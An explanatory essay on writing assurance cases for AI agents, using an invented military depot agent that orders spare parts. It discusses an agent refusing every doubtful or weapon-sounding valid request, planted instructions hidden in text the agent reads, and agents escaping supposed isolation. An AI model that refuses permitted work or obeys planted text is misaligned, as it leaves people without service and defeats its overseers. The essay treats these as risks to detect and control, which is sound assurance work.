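# How to argue that an AI agent is dependable enough for its mission

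## What an assurance case is, and what changes when the system is an AI agent

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. Operators of reactors, railways, military aircraft and oil platforms write such cases to justify putting a dangerous system to work. Organisations that give real tasks to AI agents now face a similar question about whether an agent is dependable enough for its task. An agent here is a system in which an AI model repeatedly chooses actions and takes them through tools to reach a goal.

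The people who write an assurance case use it to judge whether they trust their own system. Other people then use it to decide whether the system may enter service. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, add that those who decide should not have to redo the writers' work, but need to understand the reasoning and examine a few parts in depth. For an AI agent, the writer is the integrator, the organisation that builds the agent from its parts. The risk owner, the named person who accepts the remaining risk and answers for it, makes the decision.

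### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. Evidence is a record of something observed or measured, such as a test report or a service log. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence is enough to support the claim. Most claims worth making are too broad for a single test report to support, so the writer keeps splitting the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can settle each of them.

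Michael Holloway of NASA illustrates the method with a family decision. A teenager, Jon, asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game, and the father wants grounds for the claim that Tim is a safe driver. Holloway splits the claim into four: Tim has met the legal requirements, he has had no accident, he has a reputation for driving safely, and nothing is going on in his life that might make him drive worse than usual. A licence, an insurer's record and a few calls to other parents could serve as evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether those are the most important topics and whether they are sufficient. A father might also want to know how often young men in general crash. This objection is to the argument rather than the evidence, because all four smaller claims could be true and still not be enough to show that Tim is a safe driver.

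Evidence can also be accurate and still weak. Suppose Tim passed his driving test two months ago. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. Writing c for the claim and e for the evidence, one measure they discuss is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

The measure runs from −1 to 1 and is near zero when the evidence fits the claim and its opposite about equally well. If a careful new driver had a 99 per cent chance of two months without an accident, and a reckless one 95 per cent, the measure would be 0.04 / 1.94, or about 0.02. Tim's clean record, though true, is therefore almost no evidence that he is a careful driver. Bloomfield and Rushby do not want numbers on most evidence, because a rough "low", "medium" or "high" is enough to identify evidence this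 weak.

*Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), a later two-page summary, also separates what a piece of evidence is from what it means. The insurer's file contains no accident claim against Tim. The father takes this to mean that Tim has had no accident, but the file would not show a dent that Tim paid for in cash.

Engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram, because prose tends to obscure it. Researchers who studied industrial safety cases in the 1990s found that they had to annotate and cross-reference the text to extract the argument. The two widely used notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which came out of the University of York in the 1990s, and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which came from Adelard, a British safety consultancy.

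| Element | In Tim's case | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Tim is a safe driver" | "Goal", a rectangle | "Claim", an ellipse |
| Argument | Reasoning over licence, accidents, reputation and present circumstances | "Strategy", a parallelogram | "Argument", a rounded box |
| Evidence | The insurer's record | "Solution", a circle | "Evidence", a rectangle |
| Arrows | | Run from a claim down to its support | Run from the support up to the claim |

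A rectangle therefore means a claim in one notation and evidence in the other, which confuses people who switch between them. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body, defines some further GSN symbols. A context box gives the conditions under which a claim applies, such as a short drive in daylight. An oval with an A marks an assumption the writer has deliberately left unsupported, an oval with a J gives the reason for a choice, and a hollow diamond marks a line of argument still to be developed.

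In both notations, the writer may leave out the reasoning box where a step looks obvious. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* describes the box as optional but often good practice. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, warns that when it is left out in GSN, different readers may fill the gap with different reasoning. SCSC itself points out that a tidy diagram does not make an argument true.

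### Where safety cases came from

Britain began requiring safety cases from its nuclear industry in 1965, eight years after the fire at the Windscale reactor. Other industries followed, often after fatal accidents. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the railways' adoption to the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham rail crash of 1988, and the offshore oil industry's to the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people. The Ministry of Defence's Standard 00-56 supplied one of the most cited definitions of a safety case. The early nuclear cases were narratives about a design. Explicit arguments arrived in the late 1970s, when Britain was considering an American reactor whose shutdown system relied on computers, and engineers realised they had no good way to fit computers into the narrative.

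Meeting a standard differs from making an assurance case. DO-178C, the guideline for airliner software, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs, and a manufacturer shows that it has met them. Rushby observes that some argument must have guided the committee that chose those objectives, but the document does not set it out. This approach has worked very well for airliners. As of 2015, investigators had traced no serious incident to software that departed from its requirements. But the approach relies on past experience, so it weakens as new systems differ more from old ones. The writer of an assurance case chooses the evidence, and so has to argue that it is enough. No list of required evidence for AI agents has a track record like DO-178C's, so the integrator has to make that argument.

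Safety cases are widely used, but it is hard to establish whether they make anything safer. Reportable accidents in Britain's offshore industry fell by more than 75 per cent within a decade of the reforms that followed Piper Alpha, but those reforms did more than require safety cases. Habli and colleagues, who favour the method, concede that robust evidence of its effectiveness is lacking. They also cite the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which highlighted how a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call such cases "paper safety" and worry that safety cases for frontier AI models, which tend to concentrate on catastrophic risks, could become bureaucratic too.

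### Dependability, and why its parts conflict

Safety is seldom the only property that matters. Engineers call a system dependable when it delivers service that its users can justifiably trust, and the word covers several attributes:

- Reliability is correct service over a period, without interruption.
- Availability is readiness to serve when somebody asks.
- Safety is the absence of serious harm to people and their surroundings.
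- Security is resistance to people who try to misuse or damage the system.
- Ease of repair, or maintainability, is how readily people can fix or change it.

The field also has a fixed vocabulary for things going wrong, which *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets out. A fault, such as a design mistake or a broken component, can cause an error, which is a wrong value or state inside the system. If nothing catches the error, it can lead to a failure, which is when the system departs from its specified or expected behaviour.

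A failure can be safe and still make a system unavailable. A train that breaks down and comes to a halt hurts nobody, but its passengers are stranded and the operator has to take it out of service. An AI agent can give up availability for safety far more easily than a train, because it can refuse a task with one line of text. An agent that refuses every doubtful task will avoid almost all harm but get almost no work done. In military supply, refusing may itself cause harm, since a part that never arrives may leave an ambulance off the road. Other attributes also conflict. Each extra security check before a booking can block a legitimate order, and a quick repair to a working system may introduce a new fault.

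The mission context (the task, users, environment, adversaries and consequences of failure) determines how much of one attribute to give up for another. The integrator and the risk owner have to set acceptance criteria for each attribute that matters, because a case that argued only for safety could succeed even if the agent were useless.

### The parts of an agent

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model is a large language model, which takes in and produces text. The harness is software that runs the model in a loop, turning its output into an action and the result of that action into its next input. The scaffold is additional software that gives the model access to tools and sometimes to a memory. On each pass through the loop, the agent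 plans a step, acts and observes the outcome. A program that sends a model one question and prints the answer is not an agent because it has no loop.

Take an invented example. A military depot uses an agent to handle 200 spare-part requests a day for a deployed unit. The agent needs four things that other organisations run:

- a hosted model, which its developer operates on its own servers
- an inventory tool, which finds and reserves parts
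- a carrier's booking tool, which arranges transport
- a stock-data feed, which reports what is on the shelves

Each of the four is an external dependency, meaning a model, tool, data source or service that the agent needs and another party controls. The integrator supplies the software that connects them.

A mechanic asks for a brake part for a particular vehicle. The model reads the request and writes a query for the inventory tool, the harness sends the query, and the tool returns the answer as text. The model then picks a part number, checks it against the stock data, reserves the item and books a carrier. Many of the possible failures are merely annoying, such as a late part, a duplicate order or an unanswered request. The failure that matters most is a wrong dispatch, which is a consignment that leaves the depot with the wrong safety-critical part or in breach of dangerous-goods rules.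 It could be, for example, a brake part for a different version of the vehicle, or a crate of lithium batteries without the required declaration.

### Where the method comes under strain

In conventional critical software, engineers can trace code back to the requirement it serves. Bloomfield and Rushby describe checking that the specification matches the requirements, that the program matches the specification, and that anything in the program that no requirement called for is harmless. Engineers can't trace a language model's behavior this way, because no line of code makes it choose, for example, the right brake part. Training adjusts the model to predict text, and Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that its developers find out afterwards what it can do.

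Bloomfield and Rushby insist that an assurance case can only set out existing reasons to trust a system, not create them. Engineers writing a case for a component that somebody else built must either discover why it behaves well or place it where the system relies on it very little. Bloomfield and Rushby think that discovering why may be infeasible for AI. Others try to establish trust in the model itself through careful training, testing and built-in safeguards. Bloomfield and Rushby grant that this approach and limiting reliance on the model form a spectrum, and that both are needed in practice. The depot's integrator did not train the model and cannot look inside it, so the option it controls most fully is to reduce how much depends on the model.

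The loop causes a separate difficulty, because an agent's actions change what it reads next. Suppose the model picks the wrong part number early on. The reservation and the carrier's confirmation both come back with that number, so by the last step two official-looking documents support the mistake. The effect can outlast the request, because the wrongly reserved item disappears from the stock data and the next mechanic who needs it is told there is none. Even without such feedback, errors accumulate. If an agent had a 99% chance of getting each of ten steps right, independently of the others, it would finish only about 90% of tasks without an error. Real steps are not independent, so this figure doesn't predict how any actual agent will perform.

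Engineers have dealt with feedback in autopilots for decades, using equations for how an aircraft responds to its controls. Nobody has such equations for how a language model responds to a carrier's confirmation. Feedback also makes an agent harder to test. Statistical tests are supposed to draw on the situations that the system will meet in service, but an agent partly produces those situations itself. A fixed set of test requests will miss situations that arise only after the agent has made a particular mistake.

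An AI agent can also include parts that others control. Building critical systems from bought components is an old problem, and Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, name complicated supply chains as one reason why the car industry came to require safety cases. A carmaker can keep fitting the version of a component that it tested, but an integrator has no such control over a hosted model. Lee and colleagues point out that the provider may update the model without notice, which undermines the assumption that an organisation can freeze a system once it has assured it.

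An example from Bloomfield and Rushby suggests how such an update affects the evidence. They imagine that engineers have thoroughly validated a tool for judging test results, but against the previous version of a system whose requirements have since changed slightly. They conclude that without more information about what changed, the validation has no value for the new version. The depot's integrator would be in a similar position if it tested its agent for a month and the provider then replaced the model. The test report would accurately describe only the old agent, and the integrator might not know that anything had changed.

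## Writing the main claim and deciding how dependable is enough

"The spare-parts agent is dependable" would be a poor main claim for the depot's case. It doesn't specify the agent's version, so nobody could tell whether a provider's update had made it false. It also leaves out what the agent may do and how often it may fail, so readers could reasonably disagree about whether a test report with three wrong dispatches proves or refutes the claim.

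### Repairing a vague claim

The integrator could write this instead:

> Configuration 1 of the spare-parts agent makes at most 1 wrong dispatch per 10,000 routine requests handled within its operating limits and authority. The integrator is 95% confident of this. The claim expires after six months, or earlier if any item in Configuration 1 changes.

Four of its terms need definitions:

| Term | Meaning at the depot |
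|---|---|
| Configuration 1 | Named versions of the model, its instructions, the connecting software and the two tools, plus the format of the stock-data feed |
| Routine requests | Up to 200 requests a day from the deployed unit's mechanics, for parts on an agreed list |
| Operating limits | Requests in English, all four external services running, stock data less than an hour old |
| Authority | The agent may reserve parts and book carriers, but may not buy parts or correct stock records |

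*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots that use learned models, recommends naming much the same things in a main claim and treats a label such as "indoor operation" as too broad. "Military logistics" would also be too broad, because an agent that handles truck parts well may do badly on helicopter parts. The survey also notes that a claim can lapse without any obvious failure, for example when users or tasks change. The depot's claim therefore expires after six months even if Configuration 1 stays the same. The six-month period is a judgement, and a unit that often changes its vehicles would need a shorter one.

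The claim counts wrong dispatches, not wrong outputs from the model. If the model picks the wrong brake part and the inventory tool rejects the part number, the model has made a mistake but no wrong part has left the depot. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a British directive usually known as JSP 936, supports this approach. Paragraph 207 accepts that some systems may tolerate a level of incorrect outputs if the overall outcome is acceptable, and adds that refusing to allow for this could waste the benefits of AI. But paragraph 206 forbids using AI where the difficulty of assuring it creates too much risk.

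The integrator also has to decide how to detect wrong dispatches. A mechanic who receives the wrong part will probably complain, but a crate of batteries may arrive without anyone noticing that it was undeclared. Counting complaints would miss that error, so the depot would also need to audit a random sample of consignments.

The threshold is the highest failure rate allowed, and the confidence level is how sure assessors must be that the agent meets it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) draw the same distinction for safety in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, and suggest reading 95% confidence as an expectation of being wrong one time in twenty. JSP 936 sets no fixed confidence level. Under paragraph 209, confidence should match the ethical, safety, security and mission risk, so assessors would need less confidence in an agent that orders stationery than in one that orders brakes. Reaching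 95% confidence in so low a failure rate takes a very large number of test requests.

The case needs two more claims. One states the share of valid requests that the agent fills on time, because an agent could meet the main claim by refusing every request. The other covers what the agent does outside the operating limits, where the main claim doesn't apply. Paragraph 209 requires assurance of what the AI does wherever it may reasonably be expected to stray outside those limits, including when an adversary pushes it there. The Ministry mentions two broad options, to "fail safe" or to "fail operational". If the stock-data feed went down, a depot agent that failed safe would stop and pass its requests to a clerk. One that failed operational might keep handling urgent requests by a slower method, such as asking the storeroom to confirm each item.

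### Comparing the agent with the people it replaces

The most obvious source for a threshold is the record of the people who do the work now. Paragraph 208 of JSP 936 allows an argument that the risk from the AI is no greater than the risk from the technology or human decision-making it replaces. The Ministry of Defence gives the example of route planning, where the risk of failure should be no greater than when people planned the routes. JSP 936 calls this target "globally at least equivalent", or GALE. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) repeats the principle for British military aircraft. Both documents recommend the principle only where the existing performance targets are acceptable.

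Railways have a similar rule, which French engineers call *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), or "overall at least as good". A new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. The rule starts from a level of risk that people already live with, and it doesn't require anyone to put a price on a life. It also keeps an assessor from holding an agent to a standard of perfection that the clerks never had to meet.

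It is hard to measure how well the old system performs. *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance* (Walter and Hegemann, 2024) describes ARGO, a project at the German rail operator Deutsche Bahn that aims to inspect high-speed trains with a robot that photographs their undersides and software that looks for defects. To compare the system with human inspectors, the engineers set up a "shadow experiment", in which both inspect the same trains over a fixed period. They had no settled way to score it. If the machine misses a cracked component but finds a torn cable that the inspector missed, it is unclear whether finding the cable makes up for missing the crack. The paper also reports that the true performance of human maintenance workers is difficult to quantify.

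The depot would have both problems. An agent could send fewer wrong brake parts than the clerks but more undeclared batteries, and still look equivalent overall. A separate limit for each kind of wrong dispatch would reveal the difference. The human error rate is also less exact than it appears. Suppose the desk's rate of 2 wrong dispatches per 10,000 requests comes from one year's records. At 200 requests a day, that is 73,000 requests and about 15 wrong dispatches. With so few errors, the usual 95% range for the rate would be about 1.2 to 3.4 per 10,000.

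Even an exact comparison of average error rates would not show whether errors are spread out or clustered. Clerks share a catalogue, so their mistakes are not wholly independent, but they have different habits and notice one another's slips. The agent uses the same model for every request, so a catalogue entry that misleads it once will probably mislead it again. One agent might make a wrong dispatch every 50 days, while another might make seven in one day and none for the rest of the year. Their averages would be almost the same, but the second agent could put all of a unit's ambulances off the road at once.

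An agent's speed makes such a run worse. The desk takes a day to work through 200 requests, so a mechanic has time to ring up about the first wrong part before many more go out. An agent might handle all 200 in minutes. Its mistakes may also be unfamiliar. Mechanics who know that clerks sometimes confuse left-hand and right-hand parts will check for that, but they may not think to check a part number that looks right and comes with a fluent explanation. The Ministry of Defence warns that believable but incorrect outputs from language models can mislead human operators into poor decisions.

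Public attitudes are another reason to ask for more than equivalence. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a judgement that people's tolerance for deaths caused by autonomous vehicles is 100 times lower than for deaths caused by human drivers. A factor that large may not apply to spare parts, but it suggests that "no worse than a person" may not satisfy the people who bear the risk, even when the comparison is sound.

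### The three routes in European rail law

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) lets a company proposing a significant change to the railway choose how to justify each risk. The company first judges whether the change is significant, considering factors that include its novelty, its complexity, the worst credible failure and whether the company could go back to the old system. If the change is significant, the company must show that each hazard is acceptable by following a code of practice, comparing with a reference system or explicitly estimating the risk. It may use different methods for different hazards. An independent assessor checks the work but may not impose a method.

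A code of practice is a written set of rules that controls a particular hazard when people apply it correctly. The code must be relevant to the hazard and widely recognised in the railway industry. If it isn't widely recognised, the company must justify it to the assessor. The company may then treat the risk as acceptable without further analysis. This saves a lot of work and draws on other people's experience, but it only works if the people who wrote the code foresaw the hazard. Deutsche Bahn commissioned a search of rulebooks for machine-learning image processing across the car, medical, aviation and rail industries. Walter and Hegemann report that many were still under development and that the published ones covered only parts of the problem.

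The depot could still use this route for one hazard, the shipping of lithium batteries. Dangerous-goods rules already specify how to pack, label and declare them, so the integrator need not invent a safe method. It would have to show that the agent's consignments follow the rules. No comparable code covers how a language model chooses a brake part.

A reference system is one that has proved acceptably safe in use. It must have similar functions and interfaces to the new system, and work under similar operational and environmental conditions. Deutsche Bahn knew of none for ARGO, because the nearest existing systems assisted human inspectors and did not replace them. The depot's human desk does the same job in the same place as the agent, but it would be a doubtful reference system because a clerk can telephone a mechanic, while the agent exchanges text with software. If a new system deviates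 from its reference, the regulation requires the company to show that the new system is at least as safe, using another reference system or one of the other two routes. The comparison with the desk could therefore be part of the depot's argument under rail rules, but probably not all of it.

Explicit risk estimation is for hazards that the other two routes don't cover, and Deutsche Bahn ended up using it for ARGO. The company estimates how often a hazard will arise and how bad its consequences would be, in numbers or in words, then compares the result with an acceptance criterion. Since a 2015 amendment, the regulation has included two targets for technical systems. If a failure could directly cause an accident that kills a very small number of people, the company need not reduce the risk further once it shows that the failure happens no more than once in 10 million operating hours. If many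 people could die, the target is once in a billion operating hours.

In these targets, "directly" means that no further failure has to occur before the accident. A wrong brake part can cause a death only if a mechanic fits it and the brakes then fail. The regulation permits a more lenient target if the company can show that barriers outside the system provide the same level of safety. One wrong dispatch every 50 days is one every 1,200 hours, about 8,000 times as often as the less demanding rail target allows. The depot's barriers would therefore have to ensure that fewer than about 1 in 8,000 wrong dispatches ends in a death.

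This route makes the integrator follow a wrong part all the way to a possible injury, which is useful, but the answer can depend heavily on guesses. If mechanics catch 99% of wrong parts instead of 98%, half as many get through, so the estimate would permit twice as many wrong dispatches. The regulation requires that minor changes in assumptions should not lead to significantly different requirements, and a depot estimate built on a guess about mechanics would probably not meet it. For AI in aircraft, the Military Aviation Authority asks developers to include the uncertainty around any risk figures in the safety case.

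As well as setting a numerical target, the regulation requires a company to control systematic failures through suitable safety and quality processes. These failures recur whenever the same combination of inputs or conditions recurs. If a particular catalogue entry always misleads an agent, that is a systematic failure, and the company has to control it even if the agent performs well on average.

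### Limits on the risk to a person

Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), a principle from German rail engineering, bases the threshold on the risk of dying that people already face. "Endogenous" mortality means deaths from causes such as machines, transport, work and sport, but not illness. The European rail standard EN 50126 puts the lowest such rate of any age group, that of older children, at 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year. A single technical system may add no more than a twentieth of that, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year.

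If 500 people depended on the unit's vehicles, MEM would allow the agent to cause one death every 200 years. At 1 wrong dispatch per 10,000 requests, the agent would make about seven a year, so no more than about 1 in 1,500 of them could be fatal if the agent is to stay within that limit. MEM gives a clear limit without an older system for comparison, but it covers only deaths, and its one-twentieth share assumes that a person is exposed to about 20 such systems. It also suits passengers better than soldiers, who accept dangers that passengers do not.

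In British practice, risks should instead be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The person responsible must keep reducing a risk until the cost, time and trouble of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A risk can be ALARP and still be too high to accept, so the usual phrase is "ALARP and tolerable". The Military Aviation Authority says this test still applies when a system includes AI.

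Under ALARP, the depot couldn't stop reducing risk as soon as it reached its threshold. If a barcode check at the loading bay would catch most of the remaining wrong parts for a small sum, the depot would have to add it, which GAMAB wouldn't require. But ALARP gives a tester no figure to aim at, and two competent engineers may disagree about what is disproportionate. What is practicable also changes quickly with AI, because a safeguard that was too expensive last year may be cheap now. The depot would do best to use ALARP alongside a numerical threshold.

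### Mission risk and who may accept it

Safety risk is the chance of harm to people, and mission risk is the chance that the unit cannot do its job. A wrong brake part creates both, while a part that arrives a week late may create only mission risk. Measures that lower one can raise the other. For example, an agent that refuses doubtful requests can lower safety risk but raise mission risk.

Keeping the agent out of service also carries risks. Britain's defence leaders wrote in a letter to staff, the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), that the country would lose its operational advantage if it failed to adopt AI faster than its adversaries. Pete Hegseth, as head of the US War Department, went further in a memo to commanders, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Al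 Majalla's *From development to doctrine*). Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticises the American approach for measuring success by the pace of adoption rather than by reliability.

The depot's threshold depends on how much this unit would gain from this agent, which a general argument for speed doesn't show. The clerks already handle 200 requests a day. JSP 936 calls for a balance-of-risk judgement on using AI instead of existing technology, and recommends recording the reasons where an AI component carries major risk or worse. For the depot, that judgement should compare the agent with the desk's actual performance, including delays.

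The people who benefit from the agent may not be the people it endangers. Bloomfield and Rushby call the tolerability of risk a social and political issue that depends on who bears the risks and who benefits. A commander can reasonably judge how much delay the unit can tolerate, but should not accept more danger to drivers in exchange for faster deliveries unless somebody with authority over risks to life agrees. The depot's risk owner therefore needs authority over both the risk of delay and the risk to life, or a second signature from someone with the missing authority.

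JSP 936 bases the level of approval on the ethical risk that remains once the controls are working. The part of the Ministry that runs the project can approve minor and moderate risks itself. Major risks need oversight across Defence, and critical ones go to the second permanent secretary or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Each of these parts of the Ministry must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that people identify and manage any trade-off between ethical risk and operational effectiveness. In European rail, by contrast, the company that proposes a change must itself declare in writing that it has controlled all identified hazards to an acceptable level.

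### Setting the depot's threshold

The human desk makes 2 wrong dispatches per 10,000 requests, or about one every 25 days. The risk owner sets the agent's threshold at half that rate, 1 per 10,000 or about one every 50 days, because the agent's errors may come in runs. The lower threshold also allows for uncertainty in the human rate, since it is just below the range of 1.2 to 3.4 per 10,000 that a single year's data would support.

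No calculation shows that half is the right margin. The margin lowers the average number of wrong dispatches but does not limit how many can happen close together. An agent that made seven in one day each year would still be close to the threshold. The risk owner should therefore also limit how many consignments can leave before a person or a separate check would notice a repeated mistake.

A stricter threshold would take longer to demonstrate, and the desk would keep making its own mistakes in the meantime. The desk makes two wrong dispatches every 50 days, and an agent that met its threshold would make one, so each 50 days of delay would lead to about one extra wrong dispatch. If the agent were in fact ten times worse than the desk, it would make 20 wrong dispatches in 50 days instead of two. A few more months of testing would do little harm by comparison, unless the depot was running short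 of clerks.

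## Listing what the agent depends on and how each part can fail

If an auditor opened a crate at the depot and found the wrong brake part, they would count it as a wrong dispatch whatever the cause. The model may have picked the wrong part number, the inventory tool may have reserved the wrong item, or a storeroom worker may have taken the wrong box. The integrator has to decide how much of this chain the assurance case covers and what it assumes about the rest.

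### Drawing the system boundary

A system boundary separates what the case covers from what it treats as surroundings. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) recommends putting the parts that the designers have some control over inside the boundary. Engineers at a nuclear power station can control whether radioactive material escapes but not which way the wind blows, so the wind belongs to the surroundings, though the analysis must still allow for the worst wind.

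If the boundary is too narrow, the case misses problems that arise between parts that each work properly. Leveson and Thomas describe how an anti-theft device in rental cars brought the ferries of coastal Washington state to a standstill. The device disabled a car if the car moved while its engine was off. The ferries' motion triggered it, and nobody could drive the cars off at the port until enough tow trucks arrived. Testing a car on land would not have revealed the problem. Similarly, a depot case that covered only the model could show that the model picks the right part numbers, but miss that an inventory tool substitutes a near equivalent when a part is out of stock.

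If the boundary is too wide, the case will include many claims that nobody at the depot can act on. For example, if it included the carrier's trucks and the unit's workshop, the integrator would have to argue about drivers and mechanics it can neither inspect nor instruct. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which analyses a coding agent inside a typical AI company reconstructed from public documents. They counted only losses to the company, because including harm to society would have made the analysis too diffuse to produce usable requirements.

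The depot's boundary could run from when a mechanic's request arrives to when the consignment passes the gate. It would include the connecting software, the agent's instructions and logins, and the storeroom. Suppose it also includes a clerk who must approve every order for safety-critical parts or dangerous goods. The inner workings of the hosted model, the two tools and the stock-data feed stay outside the boundary, because the integrator can choose how to use them but not how they work. The case must still include the assumptions made about each of them.

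### Channels that nobody listed

Drawing a boundary this way assumes that someone can list every route by which the agent affects the world, but for a capable agent that list may never be complete. *embedded agency as a lens on llm systems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the theoretical version of this objection. It contrasts AIXI, an idealised agent that acts on its environment only through clear channels and without side effects, with agents that are part of their environment and have no well-defined inputs and outputs.

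The depot's agent is of the second kind. Drivers read the delivery notes it enters in the carrier's booking tool, so it can in effect give people instructions, though the integrator might regard the notes as mere record-keeping. If the agent writes "Leave at the side gate", a driver could leave a crate of lithium batteries somewhere that nobody has checked for fire risk. If an agent's channels are open-ended, the conditions it may meet are too, and operating limits written in advance cover only the conditions that somebody thought of.

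The practical reply is to limit what the agent can do, since an administrator can list all its permissions even though nobody can predict everything it might try. The software engineer Brooker (2026) argues that careful prompting raises an agent's success rate but cannot make it safe, because people want agents precisely for their flexible and creative problem-solving. The limits therefore have to be enforced outside the agent. The depot could give the agent a login that can only reserve parts and book carriers, block all other network connections, and replace the free-text delivery note with a short menu.

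Narrow permissions suit an agent with a narrow job. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, think that agents built for one task are easier to secure, because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that does everything. They accept that this makes the agent less useful. For instance, if the depot's agent could only choose from a fixed menu, it could not warn a driver about a flooded road.

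The reply also depends on the limits holding. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, found that agents in a July 2026 evaluation were supposed to be isolated but were not. An integrator should therefore treat isolation as an assumption that needs evidence. Permissions restrict only what the agent does directly, so the objection still applies wherever a person reads the agent's text and acts on it.

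### The dependency register

A dependency register is a table that lists each thing the agent relies on and what would happen if it failed. Each row covers one assumption, and the hosted model needs four rows because the agent depends on four assumptions about it.

| What the agent relies on | Who controls it | What the case assumes | What evidence exists | How a breach would show | What happens then |
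|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model: version | Model developer | The version in service is the one the integrator tested | Version name in each reply; notice clause in the contract | New version name, or new answers to a fixed set of old requests | The main claim lapses and clerks take over |
| Hosted model: continued supply | Model developer | The version stays on offer for six months | Published retirement date | Retirement notice | The integrator tests a successor; clerks fill any gap |
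| Hosted model: willingness to answer | Model developer | It does not refuse valid requests | Refusals in trials, by type of part | Unfilled requests for one type of part | Those requests go to a clerk |
| Hosted model: availability | Model developer | It answers throughout the working day | Past outages | Calls time out | The agent stops and clerks take over |
| Tools: interface | Inventory and booking suppliers | Each field keeps its name, unit and meaning | Interface documents; test orders | Rejected calls, or no sign at all | The agent stops until the integrator has repeated the test orders |
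| Tools: permissions | Suppliers and the depot's administrator | The login can only reserve and book | Permission list; failed attempts to do anything else | A purchase or stock correction under the agent's login | The administrator revokes the login |
| Isolation | Depot's network team | The agent can reach only the four services | Attempts by testers to get out | Traffic to any other address | The network team disconnects the agent |
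| Stock data: age | Feed operator | The data is less than an hour old | Time stamps | An old time stamp, or an empty shelf | Orders wait for a storeroom check |
| Stock data: accuracy | Feed operator and storeroom | Records match the shelves | Last physical count | The part in the box differs from the record | Staff check earlier orders for that part |
| Incoming text: no planted instructions | Anyone who can write a request, catalogue entry or carrier message | No such text changes the agent's task | Trials with planted text | An action that no request explains | The supervisor stops the agent and keeps its logs |
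| Approval of orders | Clerk, under the depot commander | The clerk checks the order against the request | Share of deliberate errors the clerk catches | Approvals within seconds; wrong dispatches that the clerk approved | Fewer approvals per clerk, or a separate check |

The fifth column matters most, because some breaches, such as outages, are obvious and others are almost invisible. If the inventory supplier changed the quantity field from single items to boxes of ten, the tool would accept every order as before, and the first sign would be a mechanic receiving ten times as many brake parts as they needed. Time stamps can also mislead. If the storeroom's scanner broke, the feed might keep sending the last recorded figures every few minutes with a new time stamp. The integrator would need to know when somebody last recorded a change on the shelves, as well as when the feed last sent a message.

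A silent update to the model is hard to deal with even once noticed, unless the agent's records show which version handled each request. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), a hazard analysis of tools that use language models to analyse safety, identifies two gaps in such records, which are unlogged calls to the model and a failure to distinguish outputs from different model versions. If its logs had these gaps, the depot could not tell which orders came before the update and which came after. Carlucci and colleagues add that an update can leave the safeguards tuned to the old model. For example, a clerk who has learned that the agent confuses left-hand and right-hand parts may still be looking for that mistake long after a new model has started making others.

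*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers relevant to validating agents and found 105 mainly about how agents behave but only 14 about whether results stay valid over time. These counts don't measure the papers' quality, but they suggest that an integrator will find few ready-made methods for the model's version row.

A low overall refusal rate can obscure the fact that the model refuses every request for one type of part. The model's developer may have trained it to decline requests that sound like help with weapons, and a military parts list contains many words that could trigger a refusal. If two of the day's 200 requests were for smoke-grenade launchers and the model refused only those, the refusal rate would be 1%, but the unit would never get a launcher. The register therefore records refusals by type of part.

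Many entries in the last column rely on clerks, so the clerks are a dependency too. If the depot reassigned them once the agent was working well, a half-day outage would leave about 100 requests with nobody to handle them. The integrator should record how many trained clerks the depot must keep, and the commander has to agree to keep them.

A single name in the second column can also hide a related duty that nobody holds. Carlucci and colleagues examined AI developers' published safety frameworks and found four important duties with no named person or team, including pausing or restricting an AI system. A named party could expand a system's use, but nobody was assigned to reduce it. The depot would have the same gap if its register showed who may add parts to the agent's agreed list but not who may remove them.

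### Planted instructions and tired approvers

A language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text, so anyone who can write something the agent reads may be able to redirect it. Google's security guidance for agents warns that an attacker may corrupt the reference material an agent consults. It also treats additional models, such as safety classifiers, as part of the supply chain, with their own weaknesses. If the depot used a second model to screen requests, that model would need its own rows.

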